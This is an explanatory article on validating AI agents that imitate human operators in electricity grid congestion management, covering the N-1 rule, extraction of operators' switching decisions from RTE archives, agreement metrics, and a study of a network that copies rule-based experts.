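# Validating AI agents that imitate human operators in electricity grid congestion management

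## Grid congestion, its operators and the agents modelled on them

An electricity grid is congested when a line or transformer carries more than its permitted flow, or would do so after a fault. Relieving congestion is the daily work of operators, who watch the high-voltage grid from a control room and decide when to switch equipment or ask power stations to change their output. They work for grid companies such as RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands. These companies and their research partners now build agents, which are programs that read the state of the grid and choose or propose actions. Some agents learn from operators' decisions, and others follow the steps operators take to reach them. Validating such an agent means finding out, before anyone relies on it, whether its choices keep the grid secure and how they compare with what an operator would have done. An agent can do well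 on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Thermal limits and cascades

Current heats a power line, making it stretch and sag. NREL's *On the Road to Increased Transmission*, an explainer from a US national laboratory, compares the safe maximum current to a road's speed limit and explains that a line carrying more may sag low enough to touch a tree. CIGRE's *Forecasting Dynamic Thermal Line Ratings*, a brochure from an international association of grid engineers, says that overheating can damage the conductor as well as make it sag. Operators express how close a line is to its limit as its loading, the flow as a percentage of the permitted flow. Because heat takes time to build up, a line can often carry more than its permanent limit for some minutes.

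Power divides over all the paths in a network according to physics, so nobody can send it down one chosen line. When a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line, its flow shifts immediately to the lines around it. If one of those exceeds its limit, it disconnects too, and the disconnections can spread through a region faster than any operator can react.

South-East Europe had such a cascade on 21 June 2024. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid companies, traced the two initial short circuits to vegetation that had grown too close to the lines. Losing the first line increased the load on several others but overloaded none, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Balkans blackout on June 21 occurred after two overhead lines tripped*. At 12:22 a line between Albania and Greece also failed, and loadings and voltages left their permitted ranges. Two minutes later several lines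 disconnected one after another. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and Croatia suffered full or partial blackouts.

Blackouts can start without an overload. The April 2025 blackout that cut off all of Spain and Portugal was a failure of voltage management, according to the trade publication Digital Substation's report on ENTSO-E's final investigation. An agent that keeps every line below 100% loading therefore addresses only one of several dangers.

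### N-0 and N-1

Grid companies guard against cascading failures with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. N-0 is the grid with every element in service.

For example, two parallel lines might form the only connection between two areas, each carrying 60 MW with a permitted flow of 100 MW. At N-0, with both lines working, each is loaded to 60%. If either line fails, the other must carry all 120 MW, and its loading rises to 120%. The connection is therefore congested even before a fault occurs. To satisfy the N-1 rule without further measures, the two lines together may carry only 100 MW, or 50 MW each.

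When a real grid loses a line, that line's flow spreads unevenly over many other routes. Engineers therefore need a power-flow calculation (also called a load flow) to work out the flow on every line from the generation, the demand and the way the equipment is connected. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, requires each grid company to simulate a list of possible faults this way at least every 15 minutes.

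The same rulebook can permit the 120% loading. Suppose the surviving line could safely carry 130 MW for ten minutes. The grid is then still in its normal state if the operator has prepared an action that would bring the flow back under 100 MW within that time. If no sufficient action exists, the grid is in the alert state. If a line already exceeds its limits, the grid is in the emergency state. Scoring an agent on N-1 loadings therefore requires accounting for these temporary limits and prepared actions, or the score will count permitted situations as breaches.

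### Remedial actions and when operators choose them

A remedial action is a step that relieves congestion. Topology actions, such as busbar splitting and line switching, change how the grid is connected. In a substation, lines meet at busbars, long conductors that a switch can join or separate. Busbar splitting opens that switch and divides the lines between the two halves, so power takes different routes. Line switching takes a line out of service or brings it back. Other remedial actions change the power fed into the grid. In redispatch, the grid company pays generators to raise or lower their output, and in curtailment it limits the output of wind or solar parks. The two-line example has no third route for the power, so the remedy is to move at least 20 MW of generation from the sending area to the receiving area.

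Topology actions are attractive because they use circuit breakers that the company already owns. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, note that these breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, and that a change of topology acts across the network, while a change of generation has a more local effect. Redispatch and similar measures are expensive. EU grid companies spent €4.3 billion in 2024 on remedial actions covering 60 TWh, about the yearly consumption of Austria, according to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*, a report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Researchers sometimes treat topology actions as free, and *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives them "zero operational cost". This is slightly overstated, because a topology change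 can itself cause a failure or a short circuit, and the European Commission requires grid companies to weigh that risk.

When operators act depends on how long the action takes to work. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), drawing on their work at RTE, explain in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that switching is quick, while starting a power station can take hours. Operators therefore use day-ahead planning to identify likely problems and the actions to start considering. During the day, they follow forecasts that cover the next few hours in five-minute steps. In real time, they can use only actions that still work fast enough. European rules favour acting as late as the activation time and the urgency allow, because a forecast problem may disappear by itself.

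Operators can take some actions after a fault has occurred (corrective, or curative, actions) but must take others before it (preventive actions). Marot and colleagues give an example of how the two kinds can interfere. At 7:00 an operator sees that a fault in one area around 9:00 would cause overloads, for which three corrective actions exist. For a fault in a second area around 8:30, only one preventive action is available, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to start it. The forecast may be wrong, and the preventive action may weaken the first area. The researchers give no correct answer, which suggests that grading an agent against one may be difficult.

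Operators can also badly misjudge the effect of a seemingly simple action. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006), from the association that then coordinated the continental grid, reconstructs the evening of 4 November 2006. Operators at the German company E.ON Netz had switched off a double line so that a shipyard could bring a vessel down the river Ems, which pushed more than 600 MW onto a line to the neighbouring company RWE. Shortly after 22:00 the flow on that line rose again. German rules required operators to exhaust topology actions before paying for redispatch, and the E.ON Netz staff decided to join the busbars at the Landesbergen substation. Relying on experience rather than a power-flow calculation, they expected this to reduce the current on the line to RWE by about 80 amperes. Later simulations showed an increase of 67 amperes. The line disconnected two seconds after the switching,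 others followed, and about 15 seconds later the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

The missing precaution was a simulation check, which calculates a proposed action's effect on power flows before anyone shows or carries out the action. An agent needs this check as much as a person does, because a program that has learned what operators usually do in such a situation can make the same mistake about the sign of an action's effect.

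### The operator's four steps and the agent's loop

Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) divide an operator's decision into four steps in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, a joint paper from TenneT, RTE and Delft University of Technology. The operator perceives the state of the grid, interprets it, explores possible actions and their consequences, and carries one out. In the example of the two parallel lines, the operator reads 60 MW on each, works out that losing one would load the other to 120%, tries a 20 MW shift in the simulator, and instructs the power stations. Exploration is mostly manual: operators think of a candidate, test it in their simulation tool, and think of another. Marot and colleagues add that some operators run many simulations while others rely on experience.

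Viebahn and colleagues compare these steps with the standard loop of AI and control theory, in what they call a "mirroring digital framework". An agent receives an observation of the grid, and its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, produces an action. The action changes the grid, or a simulation of it, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop repeats because the operator's task does too. An action at noon alters both the flows and the choice of actions at one o'clock.

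Observation corresponds closely to perception, and action to carrying out. Interpretation and exploration match less closely because the policy combines them. A neural network can go from observation to action in a single calculation, with nothing like an operator's trial and error, unless its developers add a simulator for it to search with. The framework shows that operators and agents face the same kind of task, but it is not evidence that they solve it in the same way.

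"Mirroring" can also mean other things, and an agent that mirrors operators in one sense need not do so in another:

- **Copying recorded decisions.** Developers extract past actions from a grid company's records and train an agent to reproduce them. The natural test is how often the agent picks the recorded action.
- **Following the same steps of decision.** This is the sense in Viebahn and colleagues. Such an agent may never have seen an operator's choice, so the test is what happens to the grid when it acts.
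- **Being judged against operators.** Here evaluators lay a program's proposals beside the operators' own plans, however the program arrived at them. TenneT's GridOptions tool, which computes its plans by optimisation, belongs here.

If agents were scored on how closely they copied operators, one that reproduced the switching at Landesbergen would score perfectly, and one that found a better action would lose marks. Marot and colleagues, who want to augment operators, advise against building assistants that mechanically mimic people, although they count imitation among the useful techniques for recommending actions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) uses "mirroring" to mean software that shows operators the patterns in their own behaviour so that they notice their biases. Such software is a training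 aid and has no bearing on whether an agent acts as an operator would.

### Why operators want help

The main argument for agents is the number of possible topologies. Viebahn and colleagues describe a part of TenneT's 110 kV grid in the north of the Netherlands where the number of solar parks is growing and there is little scope for redispatch. They let a program control only seven substations. Changing one substation at a time gives about 200 valid configurations, changing two gives about 15,000 topologies, and changing three gives about 600,000.

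The growth comes from multiplication. If the seven substations shared the 200 options evenly, each would have about 29. There are 21 ways to pick two substations and 35 ways to pick three, which would give 21 × 29², or nearly 18,000, pairs of changes and 35 × 29³, or roughly 850,000, triples. An uneven split gives somewhat fewer combinations. At the one second per power-flow calculation that Viebahn and colleagues assume, the 200 single changes take a little over three minutes, the pairs about four hours and the triples about a week. Faster software and parallel computers shorten these times, but adding another substation to the combination multiplies them again, as does checking each topology against a list of possible faults.

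The researchers compared three ways of running the area over one simulated day with near-future levels of solar generation. With the topology left alone, large overloads appeared. Searching only single changes is feasible, so a "greedy" agent tested all 200 or so at each moment and took the best for that moment. This reduced the overloads but did not remove them. An agent that had learned to plan over time removed them all, with either two or three substations reconfigured. The result comes from a single day's simulation of one small area, but it shows why choosing the best action for the present moment can fall short. Conventional control-room software has the same weakness, since it mostly analyses single snapshots.

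Marot and colleagues give reasons that have less to do with arithmetic. Operators work across dozens of screens, with few tools that suggest what to do. Learning an unfamiliar part of the grid can take them months. Renewable generation changes the pattern of flows even within a year, so solutions they learned from experience may stop working. This is also a problem for agents that copy operators, because the decisions they are trained on were made for the old pattern of flows.

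### How agents learn, and how much they may do

Imitation learning trains an agent on examples of situations, each paired with the action an expert took, so that it predicts what the expert would do. The expert may be a person, or a slower program whose choices the agent learns to reproduce quickly. Training needs only these examples, not a score for how well the grid is operated, but the agent has little basis for choosing an action in situations that the examples do not cover.

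Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error in a simulator, with a score as the reward. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal statement. At each step t the agent sees a state s<sub>t</sub>, chooses an action a<sub>t</sub> and receives a reward R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, R(s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) + … + R(s<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>H</sub>), over a horizon of H steps. The learned policy therefore depends on what the reward counts. If the reward penalises overloads at N-0 only, the agent has no incentive to respect N-1. Developers also combine reinforcement learning with imitation of experts. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* reports that training converged much faster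 when expert demonstrations were added.

Neither method settles how much an agent may do once it reaches a control room. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three modes of use:

- **Assistance.** The program gathers and combines information and may propose actions, but the operator carries out every one of them.
- **Joint work.** Operator and program can each observe, decide and act, and they need two-way communication so that both know who is doing what.
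- **Autonomy.** The program performs whole tasks by itself. The operator decides which tasks it performs and must be able to take back control when something fails.

GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid company's control room, only assists operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone explores the other modes. Marot and colleagues doubt that full autonomy suits such a critical system, because someone has to coordinate with neighbours and answer for the outcome. They also see a danger in assistance, because operators who get used to persuasive recommendations may lose the skill to manage without them and only find out when the program fails.

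## Extracting operators' decisions from grid records

Grid companies hold years of records that developers could draw on for imitation learning examples, but the records show only which switches moved, not why. In *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) devised a way to infer the reasons by simulation, using RTE's archive.

RTE archives the state of its grid every five minutes. The researchers had about 485,000 snapshots from November 2011 to August 2016, roughly 97% of the five-minute steps in that period. Each snapshot covers more than 11,000 lines, about 7,000 loads and 3,000 generators. It records the topology, the voltages and the injections, meaning the power each generator feeds in and each load draws.

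Operators switch equipment to relieve overloads, but also to isolate it for maintenance or to check that a breaker still opens and closes. RTE had no central record of the purpose of each action. In *Design and implementation of an environment*, a report on a 2018 internship project for a planned RTE competition, Lerousseau (2021) identifies another gap, the demand forecasts and generation plans needed to explain the many actions that anticipate a problem. Donnot and colleagues took inspiration from AlphaGo, the Go program that began by imitating expert players, but the purpose of a Go move is always known because every player is trying to win.

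### The optimisation problem behind an action

Donnot and colleagues assume that when operators act for security, they choose the cheapest action that is sufficient, given the information they have. At time t an operator can choose a redispatch action ρ and a topology action τ from those feasible at that moment. The operator then implicitly solves this problem:

minimise R(ρ) + T(τ)

subject to S(grid<sub>t</sub> ⊙ {ρ, τ}) = ∅

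R(ρ) is the cost of the redispatch, such as payments to generators. T(τ) is the cost of the topology action, which can include wear on the breakers and the probability that something fails. The symbol ⊙ means applying the actions to the grid. The function S returns a list of the security problems in the resulting grid, and the empty list ∅ means the grid is secure.

Congestion management is hard to solve directly because it combines continuous quantities, such as generator output, with on/off choices for more than 30,000 breakers. The researchers proposed learning from the solutions operators had already found. They considered only topology actions, which usually cost less than redispatch and had fewer established methods.

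### Two algorithms for finding remedial actions

The method asks what would have happened if nobody had switched anything. Algorithm 1 looks for breaches that the operators' switching may have prevented:

1. Take a snapshot at time t and a later one at time t + h.
2. Build a hypothetical grid that has the topology of the earlier snapshot and the injections of the later one.
3. Calculate the power flows, and store the hypothetical grid together with each breach of the limits.

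Algorithm 2 then looks for the change that made the difference:

1. List every topology change between the two snapshots.
2. Apply subsets of these changes to the hypothetical grid and recalculate.
3. Keep the smallest subset that removes the breach.

Suppose a line carries 85% of its permitted flow at 8:00. If the topology had stayed as it was at 7:00, the 8:00 injections would have loaded the line to 104%. Between the two times, operators split a busbar at one substation, took another line out for painting and tested a breaker. Applied alone, the busbar split lowers the loading to 88%, while each of the other two changes leaves it above 100%. The busbar split becomes the label for the hypothetical situation in which the line is loaded to 104%.

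If the interval h is too short, few remedial actions fall within it, but if it is too long, the hypothetical grid may be one that could never have occurred. When the researchers combined the injections at peak demand with the topology used at the lowest demand, the power-flow calculation often found no solution.

Even a realistic hypothetical grid differs from what the operator saw. In the example, the operator split the busbar sometime before 8:00, when the line was still below its limit but demand was forecast to rise. The training pair instead shows an overload that never happened, so an agent trained on such pairs learns to relieve existing overloads, while the operator was preventing one. If demand had risen less than forecast, the hypothetical grid would have been secure, and the method would have discarded a sensible precaution.

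Algorithm 1 also misses cases where redispatch was enough to prevent the overload. The later injections already include any change in generation that operators had ordered by then, so the algorithm finds no breach and the case drops out of the data.

### Results for the first half of 2012

Donnot and colleagues ran both algorithms on the first six months of 2012, with three simplifications to limit computation. They tried only 26 values of h, between five minutes and 24 hours. Instead of applying the N-1 rule, they required every line to stay below 95% of its thermal limit with everything in service, since a full N-1 check would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation. In Algorithm 2 they tested only one change at a time, because operators rarely need to act on several substations for security reasons.

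| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical grids calculated | 1,163,940 | |
| Unsafe grids | 81,476 | 7.0% of those calculated |
| Unsafe grids that one recorded change relieved | 17,587 | 21.6% of unsafe grids |
| Distinct remedial actions | 3,266 | |
| Lines that breached the limit in some grid | 2,008 | about 18% of all lines |
| Of these, lines that a recorded change relieved | 964 | 48% of those lines |

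Experts on the French grid found it plausible that the breaches were concentrated on about 18% of the lines, since some parts of the grid are weaker than others. That supports the simulation but does not show that the labels are right. The researchers did not ask operators whether the 3,266 actions were remedial.

For 63,889 unsafe grids, no single change removed the breach. The real grid at the later time contained all the recorded changes, so either several of them were needed at once or the line was above 95% in reality too. The paper does not report how many cases each explanation covers. If many cases needed a combination, the labels under-represent the harder decisions.

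*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization* (Donkiewicz, Gaul and Lübbecke, 2026) suggests that some switching actions help only in combination. Its program calculates switching and redispatch together and does not learn from operators. On synthetic grids, it found 107 optimal solutions with two switching actions, and in 28 of them at least one of the two would have raised the cost if taken alone. This can happen when two parallel lines are overloaded. Opening one pushes more power onto the other, but opening both sends the power along different routes. Operators may use such pairs less often than an optimiser does, but a search through single changes cannot recover the pairs they do use.

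The 95% limit is probably the bigger problem. Lerousseau reports that RTE's operators normally work preventively, to satisfy the N-1 rule, so much of their switching responds to overloads that would appear only after a fault. In the earlier example, two parallel lines each loaded to 60% pass the 95% test, although losing either line would load the other to 120%. Any action taken to prevent that overload goes unlabelled. The test can also accept an action that relieves a line now but leaves the grid exposed to the next fault.

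Another weakness of Algorithm 2 as printed is that it checks only that the original breach has gone, not whether the change, applied alone, causes a new breach elsewhere. In the real grid, another change may have fixed that new breach. Each label therefore needs a full security calculation before anyone uses it as a correct answer.

The 17,587 labelled grids represent fewer than 17,587 separate decisions, because one decision can appear in many pairs of snapshots. A busbar split at noon, for example, falls between the two snapshots of 12 different one-hour pairs and 288 different 24-hour pairs. The count of distinct actions can also include the same switching twice if it relieves two different lines.

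The researchers had not yet trained a model to imitate the extracted actions. Their neural networks predicted power flows on standard test grids with 30 and 118 nodes, with errors of about 1% and 2% respectively. They hoped to use this faster calculation to repeat the extraction with the N-1 rule. They would then train a second model to predict the substation where an operator would act, and check each proposal in simulation before it reached the control room. The paper shows that plausible remedial actions can be found in the archive, but it does not show that an agent can learn to operate a grid from them.

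### Operators as a standard

Donnot and colleagues give three reasons for training a model on operators' past decisions. First, they expect operators to accept proposals more readily when the proposals resemble what operators have done before, and when operators can check them with their usual tools. Second, the model can learn things that no database contains. For example, operators may avoid a breaker they know to be in bad shape, and their recorded decisions reflect this. Third, a model trained on every operator's decisions can pass experience from one operator to another.

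The most convincing argument for using records of past decisions is that they can reflect operators' unwritten knowledge. Donkiewicz and colleagues showed seven of their program's solutions to staff of the four German grid companies. The operators found all seven plausible at first assessment, but remarked that some actions might not be worth the effort, such as that of coordinating with power plant staff. The program did not account for this effort, but a record of past decisions would reflect it, at least indirectly.

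Grid records can show that operators avoid a breaker, but not whether they do so because it is worn or out of habit. If it is worn, an agent trained on the old records will keep avoiding it after a crew has repaired it. Pooling decisions from different operators raises a similar difficulty, because two operators may solve the same problem in different ways. If the data contain only one of the solutions, an agent that chooses the other scores lower even though its decision is sound.

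The researchers predicted a gain in acceptance but did not test for it. Familiarity could also lead operators to approve a usual action when a better one is available.

The assumption that operators choose optimally is harder to defend. Algorithm 2 catches some mistakes because it rejects actions that relieved nothing, such as the one at Landesbergen in 2006, which raised the current it was meant to lower. But it doesn't compare the recorded changes with cheaper or more effective actions outside the record, so it accepts any mediocre solution that worked. It also cannot find a remedy that an operator overlooked, because a decision not to switch leaves nothing in the list of changes.

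An agent trained on such data is limited by past practice. One of the German solutions split a substation into three parts, where operators more commonly use two. An agent trained only on two-way splits would have no example of a three-way split to learn from, and if it proposed one anyway, a comparison with past decisions would count the proposal as an error.

Emergencies are scarce in the records because operators are good at preventing them. Hongcai Zhang and co-authors describe the same problem in local distribution networks, which run normally for so long that very few historical samples break any limit. Counterfactual labelling helps somewhat, since it can produce an overloaded grid from an ordinary day. But operators foresaw these overloads and prevented them with routine switching, so these cases offer little guidance for an evening when two lines have already failed and the usual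 action is unavailable.

The extracted actions date from 2012, before much of today's solar and wind generation was built, so some may no longer be useful. Extending the archive to recent years would add newer actions, but the newest patterns would always have the fewest examples.

### Later agents and the experts they copied

Data pairing grid situations with operators' actions remained difficult to obtain. Lerousseau's project, which built on earlier work by Donnot, could have used such a dataset but had no access to one for the high-voltage grid. Lerousseau turned to reinforcement learning instead, since a simulator can generate as much experience as training requires.

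Imitation learning has become common. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, counts it in eight of 22 solutions for topology control. But the "expert" being imitated is often a program. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained a network on the choices of two rule-based agents. The "grid expert" of *Real time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy* (2024) is also purely rule-based. Wang, Lu and Song (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Based Dueling DQN for Real-Time Power Grid Dispatching*, had their agent clone dispatching rules and warned that cloning may bias what it learns. High agreement with any of these experts shows that a network can reproduce a program, but doesn't show whether it would act as a human operator would.

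Studies can use real grid data without using operators' decisions. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used operational data from the East China Grid. Its agents learned by trial and error to adjust generators, and the researchers compared them with a fixed rule that shares the adjustment in proportion to reserves. Two of the five agents resolved the overloads in all 20,000 test cases, and the others in at least 99.57%. The study did not use dispatchers' decisions as training examples or as the benchmark. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Research on auxiliary decision-making of power grid fault recovery*, come closer in method. They apply imitation learning to recovery after faults, using real load and renewable data from north-west China, but using real data does not establish that the expert being imitated is a human dispatcher.

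*Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses real TenneT data from the Dutch grid and compares its method with two "expert strategies". Each is a fixed topology taken from real operators. One changes a single substation and stays in place for the whole day, and the other disconnects a particular line. A fixed topology leaves out the choice of when to act and when to change back, which is much of an operator's work.

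Plans to use dispatchers' decisions date back to at least 2018, when *The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System "Artificial Dispatcher"* proposed a database of dispatchers' instructions and experience. It presented a design but no results. *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, by Dang, an engineer at the French company La Javaness, describes a more developed project, an assistant that learns from RTE operators' decisions and suggests three topology actions at a time. The assistant's historical data run from 2021 to 2023, and the plan reserves June to December 2024 for testing.

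Dang's published accuracy figures are targets, which require the operator's action to be the assistant's first suggestion in at least 70% of cases and among its first three in at least 90%. Dang also mentions a 40% fall in response times but doesn't describe how it was measured. As well as operators' choices, the labels reflect simulation results, which the system turns into scores between 0 and 1 that rank how effective each action is. This may well produce a better assistant, but it makes it harder to test the claim that the system learns from operators.

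The project's measured results come from a competition. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* reports that the best version of the system completed 150 of 208 simulated weeks. Its imitation models chose candidates from an existing knowledge base of actions, so the result is little evidence about learning from RTE's records.

Outside researchers can now examine part of those records. LF Energy's *OpenSynth Expands With D-GITT & RTE7000* (2026) describes an open archive of the French grid's real topology from 2021 to 2023, with a snapshot every five minutes and the status of individual breakers. The archive lacks the real injections and flows that Algorithm 1 needs. LF Energy elsewhere describes synthetic injections reconstructed from public aggregate data, but these can falsely indicate a threatened overload or hide a real one. Some equipment identifiers also change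 between snapshots, so a program comparing them could mistake a renamed breaker for an operator's action.

### Choosing the validation data

Because a single decision can produce hundreds of nearly identical examples, a random split would put near-copies of it in both the training and the test data. The agent could then score well by memorizing them. Splitting by time avoids this if developers leave a gap between the training and test periods at least as long as the longest interval h, which was 24 hours in the French study. The test period should come last, because in use the agent will work with data from after its training period.

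*LEAP nets for power grid perturbations* (Donnot, Donon and colleagues, 2019) shows how to make such a split more informative by using two test sets. The researchers trained a network to predict flows, not operators' actions, on real data from the Toulouse area, which has 387 lines and 192 substations. The training data ran from 2012 to May 2017. One test set was a random sample from that period, and the other covered June and July 2017. The network did better than a reference design on both. For an agent that imitates operators, the gap between its scores on two such test sets would indicate how much of its skill depends on the test resembling the training period. Two summer months are a short test, and a full year would also cover winter demand and the maintenance season.

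The same study reports that the exact topologies in the real data were "not precisely recorded", so the researchers had to use line outages as a substitute. The 2017 paper, from an overlapping team, treats the topology as known. Anyone extracting labels should first check the archived switch positions against another source, such as the control room's log, because an unrecorded busbar split would alter every hypothetical grid built from that snapshot.

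The choice of validation data can also hide a model's weakness. Dang's design involves trying several validation set sizes and choosing among them partly by how closely the actions in each set resemble those in the training data. This helps with tuning a model but tends to make it look better than it is. Dang writes that the models performed well in 2024 until a heatwave changed consumption patterns, the kind of period a validation set should contain.

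Rare events need a separate test set. Developers can withhold whole episodes, such as a storm or a day with several lines out of service, and report those results separately, since averaging them with thousands of quiet hours would hide poor performance. There will be few such episodes, and an agent that gets nine out of ten right may have a true success rate well below 90%, so developers should report the number of cases with the percentage. They should also keep the quiet hours, because the extraction method yields only situations that required action, and an agent must also recognise when to leave the grid alone.

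Operators should review a sample of the labels before anyone treats them as correct answers. They can separate remedial actions from maintenance, identify decisions they would no longer make, and name alternatives they would accept. To do this, they need the forecasts that were available at the time of the decision. Donkiewicz and colleagues tested their optimiser on 71 historical days, and it reduced simulated redispatch by about 7% compared with leaving the topology alone. They declined to compare its choices with the operators' actual decisions because the operators may have had better forecasts by the time they acted and had to respect constraints that the optimiser omitted.

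## Measuring agreement between an agent and its expert

Developers can set aside validation data and use it to compare an agent's choices with the expert's, one situation at a time. This comparison is quick and needs no simulator. It shows how well the agent copies the expert, but not whether the agent would keep the grid secure.

### Loss, agreement rate and top-k agreement

Training an imitation agent means reducing its imitation loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the expert's actions. When the agent gives each possible action a probability, a common choice is the cross-entropy loss:

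L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>)

Here N is the number of examples, and p(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the agent gave to the action a<sub>i</sub> that the expert took in situation s<sub>i</sub>. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if that probability was 90%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

The agreement rate is the share of situations in which the agent's most probable action is the expert's action. The more lenient top-k agreement is the share in which the expert's action is among the agent's k most probable ones.

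A lower loss does not always mean higher agreement. Suppose one agent assigns 40% probability to the expert's action and no more than 10% to any other. It agrees with the expert because its most probable action is the expert's, and its loss is 0.92. A second agent assigns 45% to the expert's action and 55% to another action. It disagrees with the expert, but its loss is only 0.80.

Top-k agreement suits a tool that shows operators a short list, such as the French assistant, which offers three suggestions. This agreement never falls as k grows, so developers should report k together with the number of possible actions.

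Quiet hours can inflate all of these measures. If the expert takes no action in 95% of five-minute steps, an agent that never acts scores 95% agreement even though it misses every action the expert took. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for the steps in which the expert acted.

### Why agreement is a weak proxy for safety

The agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the agent chose an equally good action or one that could cause a blackout. Two imaginary agents, each tested on the same 1,000 situations, show the difference:

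| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the expert | 700 | 990 |
| Different action that also relieves the congestion | 300 | 9 |
| Harmful action | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 99% |

Agent B's harmful action might be to switch off one of the two parallel lines in the earlier example, which overloads the other. If the agent makes ten decisions a day and one in 1,000 is this error, it will make the error about once every 100 days. A test on 200 situations would include no such error about 82% of the time, since 0.999<sup>200</sup> is about 0.82.

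Ranking by agreement puts B first, but simulating each proposed action would reveal the problem. The simulations should include the actions on which agent and expert agree, because experts make harmful choices too.

### Two rule-based experts and the network that copied them

The imitation study by de Jong and colleagues, from Radboud University and TenneT, shows how far an agent's agreement with its expert can diverge from its performance. The experts in the study are programs, so the researchers could run an imitating agent and its expert on the same simulated grid, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. An agent may rearrange the connections at one substation every five minutes, and each day starts from the default topology.

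Both experts do nothing while the highest loading on any line stays below 97%. Above that level they behave differently:

- **The greedy expert** simulates every available action and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum loading.
- **The N-1 expert** first discards any action that would leave a line at 100% or more. For each remaining action it simulates the loss of one line after another, and it takes the action with the lowest loading in the worst case. If it finds no suitable action, it acts like the greedy expert.

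The N-1 expert applies the N-1 rule to only some lines. The researchers left out those whose loss made the grid almost impossible for the greedy expert to operate. Some of the most serious faults therefore do not influence the decisions of the N-1 expert or of an agent that copies it.

Without outages, the greedy expert completed 99.7% of the simulated days and the N-1 expert completed all of them. A day counts as completed unless line failures stop the grid from delivering enough power, so a brief overload does not count against an agent. Over roughly 28,000 days the N-1 expert acted 51,716 times, twice as often as the greedy expert. It also acted in longer sequences, with another action following 36.4% of its actions, compared with 7.5% for the greedy expert.

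The training data combined the N-1 expert's choices on the intact grid with the greedy expert's choices when one of six lines was out of service. The training set had 196,477 examples and the test set had 59,150, with no 28-day scenario contributing to both. The researchers removed the steps below 97% loading, where the experts automatically do nothing, because these would have inflated the agreement rate. They also removed the days that an expert failed to complete.

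For each generator, load and line end, the network predicts the probability that it should move to the other busbar of its substation. This grid has 56 such objects, and an action moves only a few of them. If an action moves three, a network that predicts no movement is still right about 53 of the 56, or 95%. The researchers' early networks ended up predicting no movement. To counter this, the researchers used a weighted loss, which gives full weight to objects at the substation where the expert acted and at the one the network picked, and one-tenth of that weight to the rest. They also replaced each prediction with the nearest valid action, which raised agreement on the validation data from 76.2% to 78.6%.

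The network agreed with its experts 76.4% of the time on the test data and only 79.1% on the training data, so overfitting explains little of the disagreement. Many errors involved rare actions, which the network chose even less often than the experts did. Rarity does not fully explain the errors, because agreement was 82.3% on the fourth most common action but only 61.1% on the fifth.

The researchers traced other errors to situations that looked alike but had led the expert to different actions. In a sample of 2,500 validation examples, they matched each example with the one most similar to it. The network agreed with the expert 93% of the time when the expert had taken the same action in both examples, but only 44% of the time when the expert's actions differed.

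These errors probably occur because the experts' simulations used a forecast for the next time step that the network never received, though the researchers did not test this. If so, more training on the same inputs would not remove them. An agent trained on operators' records could make similar errors, since operators also act on forecasts that the records lack.

### Running the grid with 76% agreement

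The researchers then let the network run the grid, alone and with different amounts of simulation. In the test with random outages, the simulator disconnected a line for four hours twice a day.

| Agent | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 59.80% | 46.57% | |
| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 expert | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4.7 s |
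| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.0006 s |
| Network with simulation check | 98.95% | 89.62% | 0.011 s |
| Hybrid with greedy expert | 99.85% | 93.76% | 0.033 s |
| Hybrid with N-1 expert | 99.97% | 95.17% | 0.093 s |

The network chose a different action from its experts on almost a quarter of the test examples, yet it completed 96% of days without outages, so most of these differences did no lasting damage. However, de Jong and colleagues observed that the network occasionally failed to complete a day because of a single bad action.

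The simulation check targets harmful actions by blocking any that would push the maximum loading above both its current value and 100%. The agent then does nothing instead. Over the roughly 5,600 days tested, the measured failure rates imply about 210 failed days for the neural network alone and about 60 with the check. But the check does not search for a better action, so the agent can still miss one that would have relieved the congestion.

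The hybrid agents add that search. They use the network and the check while every line stays below 100%, and switch to one of the rule-based experts when a line exceeds it. With the N-1 expert as backup, failures without outages fall to about two in 5,600 days. The hybrid needs about one-fiftieth of the N-1 expert's computing time per decision because it rarely runs the slow search.

With random outages, both hybrids completed more days than either expert, which copying alone cannot explain. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the network's preference for common actions leads it to topologies that work under many conditions, while the experts sometimes choose a rare action that suits only the current conditions. If this is right, some of the disagreements that lower the network's score make it a better operator.

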